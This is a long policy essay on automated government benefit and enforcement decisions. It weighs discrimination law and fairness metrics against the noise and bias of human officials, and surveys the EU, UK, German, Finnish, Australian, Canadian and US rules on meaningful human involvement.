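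A measure of group fairness can change depending on whom the group is compared with. Group X's claimants could compare themselves with all residents, all claimants or only people with the same kind of claim. The Court has usually looked at how widely the disputed rule applies. It rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, but accepted figures for Bavaria in a case about Bavarian civil servants. In another case, a lender demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. The claim failed because the Court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

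The Court has seldom given a number for how large a difference must be to raise a presumption of discrimination, instead using phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". It found such a presumption where 87% of the part-time workers affected were women, while one of its advocates general, who advise the judges, thought 60% would probably be too low. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to bring an unfair dismissal claim in Britain, and the Court did not consider the difference large enough. The difference looks larger when judges compare those who did not qualify, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, because women were 38% more likely to be shut out.

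Courts have often asked only whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed, a test that protects smaller minorities less. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a firm with 100 white and 10 black employees. If a rule harms all 10 black employees and 10 white employees, black employees are only half of those harmed, not a majority, even though the rule harms all of them and only a tenth of their white colleagues.

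A rule that disadvantages a protected group is still lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An agency must use a less discriminatory method if one would work as well. The Dutch authority pointed out that the tax administration could have asked whether an applicant was lawfully resident, which affects entitlement, instead of relying on nationality. In the example, a court would have to decide whether finding 320 overpayments in Group X justifies stopping 80 correct payments. The answer would depend on how long the payments stopped and what the claimants lived on in the meantime.

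Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a deliberate strength of the law. They also argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide these questions, so developers should not settle them by default when picking a measure.

This is a strong argument about who should decide, but the case law does not prove that fairness "cannot be automated". The cases show how European judges had ruled up to 2020, and a legislature could still set a threshold. American regulators have had a rule of thumb since 1978, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Some of the flexibility is also inconsistency. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the best approach was to compare both those who meet a rule and those who do not, for each sex. Wachter and colleagues criticise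 it for often looking at only one of the two.

### Conditional demographic disparity

To make the comparison more consistent, Wachter and colleagues propose that agencies and courts use conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence. They adapt it from earlier work in computer science. It compares the protected group's share of the people who got a bad outcome with its share of the people who got a good one, among people who are alike in some relevant way. If R stands for the attributes they have in common, then

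A_R = protected people with R who got the good outcome ÷ all people with R who got it

D_R = protected people with R who got the bad outcome ÷ all people with R who got it

There is a disparity if D_R > A_R. Without the condition R, this is ordinary demographic disparity.

One example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, which looked like discrimination. The table shows women's share of those admitted and of those rejected in six departments, with the department as R.

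| Department | Women among admitted (A_R) | Women among rejected (D_R) | Disparity against women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% | No |
| B | 5% | 4% | No |
| C | 63% | 66% | Yes |
| D | 49% | 47% | No |
| E | 64% | 68% | Yes |
| F | 52% | 47% | No |
| All six, no condition | 32% | 46% | Yes |

Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When the departments' figures are averaged, weighted by number of applicants, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in their favour. The averaging matters because checking enough attributes one at a time will turn up some disparities by chance.

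The weak point is the choice of R. If most people paid every four weeks were women, the calendar-month rule that refused Joan's claim would refuse more women than men, and the unconditional figures would show this. If an analyst added pay frequency as a condition, the disparity could disappear, because the rule treats four-weekly paid men just as badly. But pay frequency is what the rule gets wrong, so conditioning on it would hide the fault. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) makes the general point that deciding which conditions are legitimate is a value judgement, much like deciding whether a rule has an objective justification.

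Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of conditions and the threshold for an unlawful difference to the courts, and say that their measure cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal or justified. They offer it as an early warning and as a common set of figures that both sides can use in their arguments. Such figures are useful because a refused claimant rarely sees anyone else's result and may never suspect discrimination. But to produce them, the agency has to hold or infer data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which many agencies do not collect.

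A good score also does not protect people whom the law doesn't recognise as a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that software can sort people into new classes that match no protected characteristic. People on four-weekly pay, like Joan, could be one such class.

### Attempts to reconcile the law with the measures

Other researchers think more of the law can be written as a formula. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) proposes that developers minimise "conditional estimation disparity". Roughly, among people who are alike in legitimate respects, a model's estimates should not differ between groups by more than the groups really differ. The paper warns that forcing equal results despite a real difference, such as one linked to age in financial services, could harm the protected group and would probably be unlawful. Minimising this disparity is a better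 target than equal results everywhere, but it requires knowing the real difference, and an agency does not know that if its investigators have watched one group more closely.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) tests for indirect discrimination at the level of individuals, by comparing members of a protected group with similar people outside it to see whether their outcomes differ. This is close to what a court does when it looks for a comparator, but the method assumes that people can agree on who counts as similar, which is what much of the argument in court is about.

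A third reply is that software changes less than Wachter and colleagues suggest. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which discusses American law, compares hiring cases with and without an algorithm and concludes that the legal question is the same in both. Proving discrimination is the harder part, and claimants may need statistics in either case if they have no documents that reveal an employer's motives.

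Nearly everyone in this debate would let a judge see the results of statistical fairness measures. They disagree about how much a formula can settle before a case gets to court. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software, recommends the measures for spotting risks, but accepts that a court may find discrimination in a system that passes one, and may accept a disadvantage that is justified. None of the proposals removes the need to decide which people are alike and which differences are legitimate.

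### Who has to choose, and how often

Someone therefore has to choose which errors matter most and which groups to compare. But the arithmetic does not require an official to make that choice again for every claimant. A legislature or regulator could make it once, in public, before the software is used. For example, it could require that the software stop the payments of no more than 5% of correctly paid people in any group, and accept that the software will miss more overpayments as a result. That would also address much of Wachter and colleagues' concern about developers, as long as courts could still overrule the choice.

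The legal steps support the same conclusion. A claim of indirect discrimination challenges a rule or practice and its effect on a group, so a judgment against the rule can help everyone it affects. An official reviewing one file from Group X sees none of the figures in the first table. If each official tried to correct for them privately, two people with the same facts could get different answers depending on who handled their file. These are good reasons for people to examine the system, but not to review each case.

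The choice would need revisiting when the facts change. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court accepted that judges may need to assess a law's effects at different dates, because a rule that burdens women when it comes into force may stop doing so later. If overpayments in Group X fell to 20%, the conflict in the example would disappear.

An agency could reduce a disparity by requiring stronger evidence to flag someone in Group X than in Group Y. Weerts and colleagues compare these group-specific thresholds to hiring quotas, which the Court of Justice has treated strictly. It has rejected automatic priority for women, but it allowed a quota that made an exception when reasons specific to an individual man favoured him. By analogy, an agency might be allowed to set different thresholds only if someone could consider the individual's circumstances, which would bring back case-by-case judgement. The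 comparison comes from employment law and may not apply to benefits.

Choosing a fairness measure also does not help the 80 people in Group X who have already lost payments they were owed. A different measure might have changed that number, but each of these people still needs a way to get the money back.

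## The case for deciding without a human check on each case

In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a US federal advisory body, Coglianese insists on comparing automated systems with officials doing the same job, because officials can also be biased, opaque and hard to hold to account. If a system stops correct payments to 80 people in Group X, that alone is not a reason to bring officials back, because they might have stopped 150.

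Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, goes further and argues that if a tool is flawed, the state owes people a better tool rather than a check by an official who may be less reliable. Coglianese endorses this view in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), except in one-off cases and fundamental choices between values.

On this view, having officials check every result can do harm. Suppose software wrongly refuses 5 in 100 eligible claimants, and officials working alone would wrongly refuse 10. If officials can overrule the software, they will bring back some of those extra mistakes unless they are good at telling its errors from its correct answers.

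In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. How strong the argument is depends partly on how officials actually decide, which researchers have studied closely.

### The luck of the draw

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, uses the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgement, such as different decisions in the same case. He gives three sources of noise in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review. One judge may be stricter than another about everything. One judge may doubt claims of depression while another doubts claims of chronic pain. The same judge may also be harsher when tired.

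The outcome of an American asylum case can depend heavily on the judge. *Asylum* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 595,795 applications completed between 1995 and 2014. For the period from May 2007, it estimates how an applicant who was average in everything the auditors could measure would fare before different judges. The chance of asylum varied by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points for people who first applied in immigration court. But the auditors could not measure the strength of each claim, because the courts' computer system tracked workloads and not the details of cases.

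TRAC, a research group that publishes court data, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that one San Francisco judge granted 97.1% of asylum claims over the six years to August 2025, while another granted 4.8%. Some of the gap between these raw figures probably reflects differences in the cases, since some judges may hear more detained people or people without lawyers.

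The auditors had better data on disability benefits. After allowing for the claimant's impairment, age and other factors, GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) found that the chance of winning a typical appeal could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between a strict judge (5th percentile) and a lenient one (95th percentile). Maestas, Mullen and Strand studied the examiners who make the first decision in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work* (2013). They estimated that a stricter or more lenient examiner could change the result for 23% of applicants.

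*A safety net for all* (Bergmark and Stranz, 2023) compared three surveys that asked Swedish welfare caseworkers to decide identical written cases. In one case, a 22-year-old man has quit his job for a six-month holiday, has been home for ten days and has no money. The surveys covered 211 caseworkers in 1994, 121 in 2003–04 and 1,005 in 2018. Disagreement grew between the surveys, although the government had introduced a compulsory national minimum in 1998 to reduce differences between municipalities. The growth may partly reflect changes in which municipalities took part, and caseworkers may treat a real person differently from how they answer a questionnaire. But differences between claims cannot explain the disagreement within each survey, because all its caseworkers read the same cases.

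Inconsistency can also be reduced without software. The gap between American disability judges narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, and officials credited training and quality checks. Some of the variation also comes from generosity. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that Dutch assessors' discretion favoured lower-wage applicants on average but also exposed them to more variation between assessors. Firmer rules can reduce this variation but not eliminate it, and they may also take that advantage away from poorer applicants.

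### Consistently wrong

Treating like cases alike is worth something even when the treatment is harsh, because nobody loses money through being assigned the wrong official. But consistency is only half of accuracy. For decisions about amounts, statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average distance from the right answer, and noise is the spread around that average. Suppose a man needs 20 hours of home care a week and four assessors would award him 14, 18, 22 and 26. Their average is exactly right, so the bias is zero, and the squared noise is (36 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 20. Software that always awards 17 hours has no noise and a squared bias of 9, so it beats the assessors. Software that always awards 15 has a squared bias of 25 and does worse than they do, though it gives the same answer every time. (The formula counts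 an hour too many as being just as bad as an hour too few, which the man might dispute.)

The asylum courts also show why agreement is weak evidence of fairness. In June 2026 American immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Trump administration had replaced many of the judges, but three-quarters of the 130 who had decided cases throughout the previous six years were also denying a larger share of claims than in 2021. Such a high denial rate leaves judges less room to differ from one another. If they denied every claim, they would agree completely, but many of the denials could still be wrong.

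Software also spreads a single mistake to more people. If 20 of an agency's 50 officials misread four-weekly wages, they will wrongly refuse about 400 of every 1,000 claimants like Joan, while software with the same misreading will refuse all 1,000. Disagreement between officials can warn of a mistake, because a refused claimant may know somebody in the same position who was paid. When everyone gets the same wrong answer, it looks like the rule, as it did with New Zealand's heating payments.

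Sunstein's claim that algorithms "give the same answer every time" also needs updating. It's true of fixed rules in code and of a points table like Kentucky's, but the tests described earlier showed that it isn't reliably true of language models. An agency that replaced its staff with a language model could introduce a new source of noise.

### Prejudice in officials and in records

Officials can agree with one another and still share a bias. A simulation of bail decisions in New York City, published in 2018, is one of the best-known attempts to measure the effects of such biases. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and asked what would have happened if its risk rankings of defendants had decided who stayed in jail. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite the result that jailing could have fallen by up to 42% with no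 increase in crime. The simulation's main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court.

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein writes that the strictest judges were strict with everyone, not just the riskiest defendants. By choosing better whom to jail, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein blames "Current Offense Bias", judges' tendency to give too much weight to the current charge. A defendant with a minor charge and a long history of missed court dates would seem safer than he was.

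These figures are estimates of what might have happened, and no court let the model decide. Nobody could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if free, so the researchers inferred it from similar defendants whom judges had released. That inference could be wrong if judges noticed something in court that the records left out. The simulation also assumed that courts would follow the model's ranking, but real judges often override such scores. Today's models may well predict better, but researchers would still have to infer what jailed defendants would have done.

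Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compare people and machines more directly in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, a study of traffic enforcement in Chicago. They estimated the racial make-up of drivers on the city's roads from phone location data for about 46 million trips and census data for the neighbourhoods linked to the phones. They then compared it with the racial make-up of the people who got speed-camera tickets and of the people whom police stopped.

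| | Share of drivers | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers, on roads where they are half of all drivers | 50% | about 54% | about 70% |
| White drivers, on roads where they are half of all drivers | 50% | about 50% | under 20% |

The figures come from *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, an article by the researchers, Xu, Levinson and colleagues. "Unbiased" goes a little too far. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* reports that the cameras ticketed Black drivers at slightly higher rates than their share of traffic would predict, and that one of the researchers said the reason was unclear. The researchers also had to guess race for the camera tickets from the neighbourhood where the city mailed them, whereas police reports record it. Even so, the gap between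 54% and 70% is large.

The comparison does not establish who was speeding. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* adjusts police speeding stops in ten American cities for how people drove. On average, in areas with more non-white residents, police made more stops than driving behaviour would explain. But the pattern varied widely, and in Houston it was reversed. An agency therefore can't assume that its own officials are as biased as Chicago's police appear to be.

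A speed camera is an unusually easy case for automation because it only measures a car's speed and compares it with the posted limit. People still choose where to install it, and comparing its tickets with the traffic on that road would not reveal an unfair choice of roads. A model trained on Chicago's police stops to predict which drivers to stop would be different, because it would repeat the officers' pattern as if it were correct.

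Defenders of automated decisions accept that software can be biased. Coglianese and Lai write that when software is trained on past human judgements, human bias will often be the source of its bias. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, adds that discrimination may also have affected the outcome an algorithm has to predict. But defenders argue that an agency can adjust a model mathematically, while prejudice in thousands of officials is very hard to remove. This argument is good only where the agency knows the true rate of the predicted outcome in each group.

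### The cost of waiting

People can lose their homes while waiting a year for a correct decision. In 2016, American disability claimants appealed about 698,000 decisions to judges, who closed about 637,000 cases, so the backlog grew by roughly 60,000. The Social Security Administration curtailed two of its five types of quality review so that it could move staff to speed up decisions. A system that relies on people may therefore have to do less checking to keep waiting times down.

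*Does Delay Cause Decay* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) measured how waiting for a decision affects disability applicants' later employment. It compared similar applicants who waited for different lengths of time because some examiners work more slowly than others. Longer waits reduced applicants' employment for years afterwards, apparently because people who spend a long time out of work find it harder to return.

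Louise Upston, New Zealand's social development minister, relied partly on this argument when Parliament passed a bill in May 2026 to allow wider automation. Her ministry makes millions of decisions a year, and she blamed unnecessary manual work for delays to clients. She says automating the straightforward decisions will give case managers more time with clients, and she expects it to improve consistency and reduce errors and debt (New Zealand Government, 2026).

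Fast decisions help claimants most when their claims are approved. Joan's refusal went out overnight, but she gains nothing from getting a wrong answer quickly, and her appeal would join a queue. If fast refusals produce more appeals, automation moves the delay to a later stage, when the claimant is already without the money. It can also stop payments faster than staff can deal with the consequences, as happened in New Zealand's annual benefit checks. Clients benefit from the time software saves only if the agency keeps its case managers, and a minister under pressure to cut costs may not keep them.

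### Testing on past cases

Before launching the rule that refused Joan, the agency could have run it on every claim from the previous year. Sorting the refusals by pay frequency would have quickly exposed the problem. The agency could also have changed one fact, such as replacing two payments of £700 with monthly pay of £758, and seen the refusal become an award. Nobody can properly test an official this way, because she remembers the first version of the case and may not know why she decided it as she did. In Sweden, researchers had to visit welfare offices in three decades to learn how caseworkers would handle a few invented claims.

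Automated systems can also be quicker to repair. Coglianese and Lai argue that correcting a single algorithm may be easier than retraining a large number of officials. This is the best answer to the worry that one fault affects everyone at once, since a correction does too. But new code changes only future decisions, and does not by itself repay job seekers like Australia's for the payments they have already lost.

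A test also needs correct answers to compare the software's decisions with. If an agency uses its officials' past decisions, a perfect score means only that the software agrees with the officials, including on their mistakes. To find those mistakes, someone has to look for facts missing from the file. In the case of Colin, who lost his benefit while in hospital, that would mean phoning him. This work is slow, but an agency needs to do it only for a sample of cases.

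Old cases are also a poor guide when circumstances change. Coglianese and Lai cite an economic forecasting model that works in normal times but fails in a pandemic. They add that human judgement can fail then too, so software only needs to perform better than the officials would.

Code is easier to test than a human mind, but this helps the people harmed by a decision only if someone independent can run the tests. Usually the agency has the power to test and the claimant does not. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to open their design choices to peer review and public comment, but they think exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement could legitimately keep some systems from public view. They expect American agencies to satisfy their duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how an algorithm works and what data it uses. Joan would learn nothing about four-weekly wages from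 such an explanation. Coglianese and Lai also say that people who bring discrimination claims against machine-learning systems face "an uphill climb".

### How many decisions qualify

The more careful defenders of automation attach conditions to it. Upston's are that decisions must be straightforward and require no discretion, and her statement adds that the automation she means is not generative AI. Coglianese and Lai would go further and let machine learning replace officials in some matters that now call for judgement. But they advise against automation altogether unless the agency meets four preconditions:

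- It has the money and skilled staff to build, test and oversee the system.
- It can state the goal with mathematical precision. "Fairness" and "reasonableness" are too vague until someone defines them and decides how much accuracy to give up for them.
- It has a large amount of relevant data, which rules out truly one-off cases.
- The data fit the people about whom the system will decide.

Even then, they say, the agency should check that the software improves on existing practice for the people it affects, and consider how serious the remaining errors would be. A postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but nobody should accept greater safety risks on oil rigs to save money.

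Scotland's child payment and New Zealand's benefit renewals add the condition that software may decide only in the claimant's favour. Sunstein's reasoning about errors supports this condition. He suggests that it might be acceptable for an algorithm to pay three undeserving people if it also paid a million deserving ones. An agency can bear the loss from a wrong award far more easily than a claimant can bear a wrong refusal.

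Together these give four conditions: a clear rule, no discretion, good data and a favourable result. The table combines the first two and applies all four to decisions described so far.

| Decision | Clear rule, no discretion | Good data | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award of the Scottish Child Payment | Yes | If records are current | Yes |
| Renewal of Jobseeker Support in New Zealand | Yes | If the client's details are current | Yes |
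| Refusal of Joan's rent supplement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed-camera ticket in Chicago | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bail | No | Outcomes unknown for people in jail | Sometimes |
| Swedish social assistance | No, the law promises a "reasonable level of living" | Often incomplete | Sometimes |
| Asylum | No | Often incomplete | Sometimes |

Upston gave no figure for how many of her ministry's millions of decisions qualify. American disability benefits give a rough idea of how the conditions work in a large programme, because officials decide each claim in up to five steps. At the first step, they reject anyone who earns more than a set amount ($1,170 a month in 2017 for people who are not blind). At the second, they reject anyone whose condition is not severe or lasting enough. At the third, they award benefits if the condition matches or equals one on an official list. At the last two, which require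 the most judgement, they consider whether the claimant could do their old job or any other. The share of decisions made at those last two steps rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014.

So about half of these decisions fail the test on discretion alone. The first step has the clearest rule, but it can only produce a refusal. The third step is the most promising, since software could award benefits where medical records plainly match the list and leave every other claim to staff.

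Many individual decisions may still meet all four conditions, because agencies constantly renew payments for people whose circumstances have not changed. But every refusal, suspension and penalty fails the last condition by definition, and those are the decisions that can leave someone like Joan without enough money for rent.

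## What the law allows and what counts as meaningful human involvement

Laws on automated decisions depend on whether the legislature has authorised the software, whether the case calls for judgement, how serious the effects are, and whether an official really took part. Few depend on whether the result helps or harms the person. The official's involvement often determines which rules apply. An agency that has an official approve every refusal may escape the rules on automated decisions, but only if regulators and courts accept that the official did more than click to approve.

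### A ban with exceptions

In 1978 France prohibited administrative and private decisions that judged someone's behaviour solely from an automated profile. A wider European Union rule has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 would cover the refusal of Joan's rent supplement, because the refusal settled her legal claim and no official opened the file.

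The ban in Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards. Only the third is much use to a benefits agency, because it has no contract with its claimants, and somebody who needs the money for rent is hardly free to withhold consent. So a European government can automate refusals, but it has to find or pass a law that allows them.

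An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an official sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant, who asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied the score.

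The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, since the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so. It also held that the ban applies even if the person never invokes it. Where a law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

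This matters to any public body that uses risk scores. If caseworkers stopped payments in 97 of every 100 claims that a fraud model flagged, the flag would probably count as the decision, whoever signed the letters. If they looked into all 100 and stopped 40, it probably would not. The Court gave no percentage. The German judges who referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling leaves a wide range of lower rates undecided. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back for a lower court to establish how far employment counsellors relied on the estimates.

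In 2025 the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data. It suggested that an organisation could explain a result by showing how far different data would have changed it. The organisation could tell Joan in one sentence that the same yearly income, paid monthly, would have led to an award.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The rewrite would also have made it easier for companies to claim that a contract required an automated decision. In another paper, EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with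 human intervention reduced to a formality. Benefits agencies had less to gain from the rewrite because they rely on authorising laws rather than contracts.

National governments seem to have rejected the rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents them, dropped it from its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, lists the main GDPR changes then in the compromise, and none concerns automated decisions. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22 either.

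The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two institutions will then negotiate. A draft from two of its committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But the wording could still change, because members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The existing ban stays in force until the two institutions agree.

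### Permission with safeguards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version, the UK GDPR. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions in most circumstances, provided that it does four things:

- It gives the person information about the decision.
- It lets them make representations about it.
- It lets them obtain human intervention.
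- It lets them contest the decision.

None of these requires an official to look at the case before the letter goes out. Joan's letter gave her the total, the limit and a phone number, so the agency could meet most of the requirements by ensuring that whoever answers the phone can reopen the decision. But the claimant has to start the process, and many people will assume that a letter stating a total and a legal limit is right.

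The rules are stricter for "special category" data, which includes data about health and ethnic origin. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains when software may make a significant decision based even partly on such data. The person must have given explicit consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or the law must require or authorise it. Decisions that rely on a contract or the law also need a recognised reason of substantial public interest.

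This has an odd result for Colin, who lost his benefit while he was in hospital. Software that records only "did not attend" and "no contact" uses no health data, so the ordinary safeguards are enough. If the agency improved the software by linking it to hospital admissions, the stricter rules would apply. There are good reasons to protect medical records, but here the law makes it easier to automate a decision that ignores illness than one that takes it into account. An agency could avoid this problem if it had a clear legal power to use hospital data when deciding sanctions.

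Police and other law-enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The four safeguards are the same, but a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse, so a favourable decision needs none of them. The police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This exception is stricter than the main rule in one respect, because a person must reconsider the decision even if the suspect never asks.

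It is less clear whether Joan's refusal counts as a "decision" at all. The ICO's draft excludes cases where software applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a business's rule about which payment cards it accepts. A £1,000 income limit looks very similar. But the draft also lists refusing a benefit as a typical legal effect, although its example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, which means evaluating a person from their data. If the exclusion covered Joan's refusal, she would have to rely on whatever appeal the benefit rules provide.

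That would be a poor reading of the law. Joan's software had to work out her income as well as compare it with a limit, and it got her income wrong.

### A line drawn at discretion

Other countries let software decide only where officials would have no choice to make. Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is the freedom to choose an outcome, such as whether to close a business that has broken the rules. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

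German benefits decisions fall under a separate rule, section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code. Software may decide a case unless something about it calls for an official to handle it personally. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and that the automated procedure would otherwise miss. If the rule applied to Colin excused hospital patients, and his sister had told the agency where he was, the agency could not lawfully leave that information out of the automated decision.

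Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, lets an authority automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. If Colin had overslept after a night at his neighbour's bedside, an official would judge whether that was a good reason, and software could do the rest. The software must follow rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes models that learn their own rules from past cases. Claimants must be able to seek reconsideration free of charge, unless they got what they asked for.

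New Zealand's welfare amendment of May 2026 follows the same approach, at least as ministers present it. The government says the amendment also writes duties on bias, transparency and appropriate human oversight into law. But the Green Party understood the bill to cover any benefit decision. The minister has promised to avoid discretionary decisions, which describes how the ministry will use its power. If that limit is only a policy, a later minister could change it without asking Parliament.

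Drawing the line at discretion lets the legislature set it in advance, so nobody has to measure how hard an official thought. This works well where a rule excuses anyone with a "good reason". It does much less for Joan, or for Colin when he is the patient, because their rules leave no discretion. These laws permit automation where an official could not lawfully reach a different result, even if that result is unfair.

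It also matters who decides that a case needs no judgement. In Finland, the authority decides this before it automates anything. An agency under pressure to save money could turn a loose standard into a fixed one by instructing staff that only hospital stays and funerals count as "good reasons". Cases would then need no judgement, but only because the agency had removed judgement from the law it was supposed to apply. Courts can correct this if somebody brings a case.

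Australia has gone further in giving decisions to computers, which raises the legal question of whether a computer can make a decision at all. In 2018 its Federal Court considered a letter that a computer had generated after an official entered a man's details into a template. The letter appeared to waive much of the interest on his tax debt. The judges held, two to one, that nobody had decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process as well as an announcement, so the man could not rely on the letter. Australian statutes can avoid this problem by treating a computer's result as the decision of the official in charge, which also gives claimants a decision to appeal.

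A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, lets computers make "evaluative determinations". German and Finnish law reserves this kind of judgement for officials. The scheme's existing legislation uses terms such as "reasonable and necessary" support, whose meaning depends on how the person lives and who already helps them. Treating a computer's determination as an official's decision makes someone answerable for it, but does not mean anyone weighed those facts.

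### Duties that grow with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets duties according to how serious a project's effects could be, using four impact levels. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The 15% deduction that departments earn for strong safeguards moves the project described earlier from Level III to Level II, so it no longer needs a human decision-maker. Departments report these safeguards themselves in the questionnaire, which weakens the argument that careful testing makes individual checks less necessary.

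American federal agencies follow White House memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", a qualifier that gives agencies considerable discretion. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements.

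The EU's AI Act has a similar "high-risk" class, which includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse a result and stop the system. The Act also requires agencies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

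These duties were due to start in August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* records that Parliament and the Council both wanted to delay the start until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefits software. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require anyone to examine each decision. A system that issues thousands of refusals a week might comply if one trained overseer watched a dashboard and could reverse any of them. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal separately. An agency therefore can't assume that an overseer who satisfies the AI Act also keeps its decisions from being "solely" automated under the GDPR.

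The American memorandum and the AI Act also leave a large gap by covering only AI and excluding software that simply follows rules written by people. Canada's guide leaves out some simple rules too. Yet ordinary code refused Joan's claim and wrongly cancelled Australian job seekers' payments. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that simple software is safe because people can read it.

### What makes involvement meaningful

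Laws that depend on human involvement need a way to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. They also warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply a machine's profiles without actually influencing the result.

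The ICO draft is more detailed. It says the reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the underlying data into account. The reviewer must do this for every decision, before it reaches the person it affects, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. Australian aged care assessors, who enter answers but cannot change the outcome, would therefore not make a decision less automated under the British guidance.

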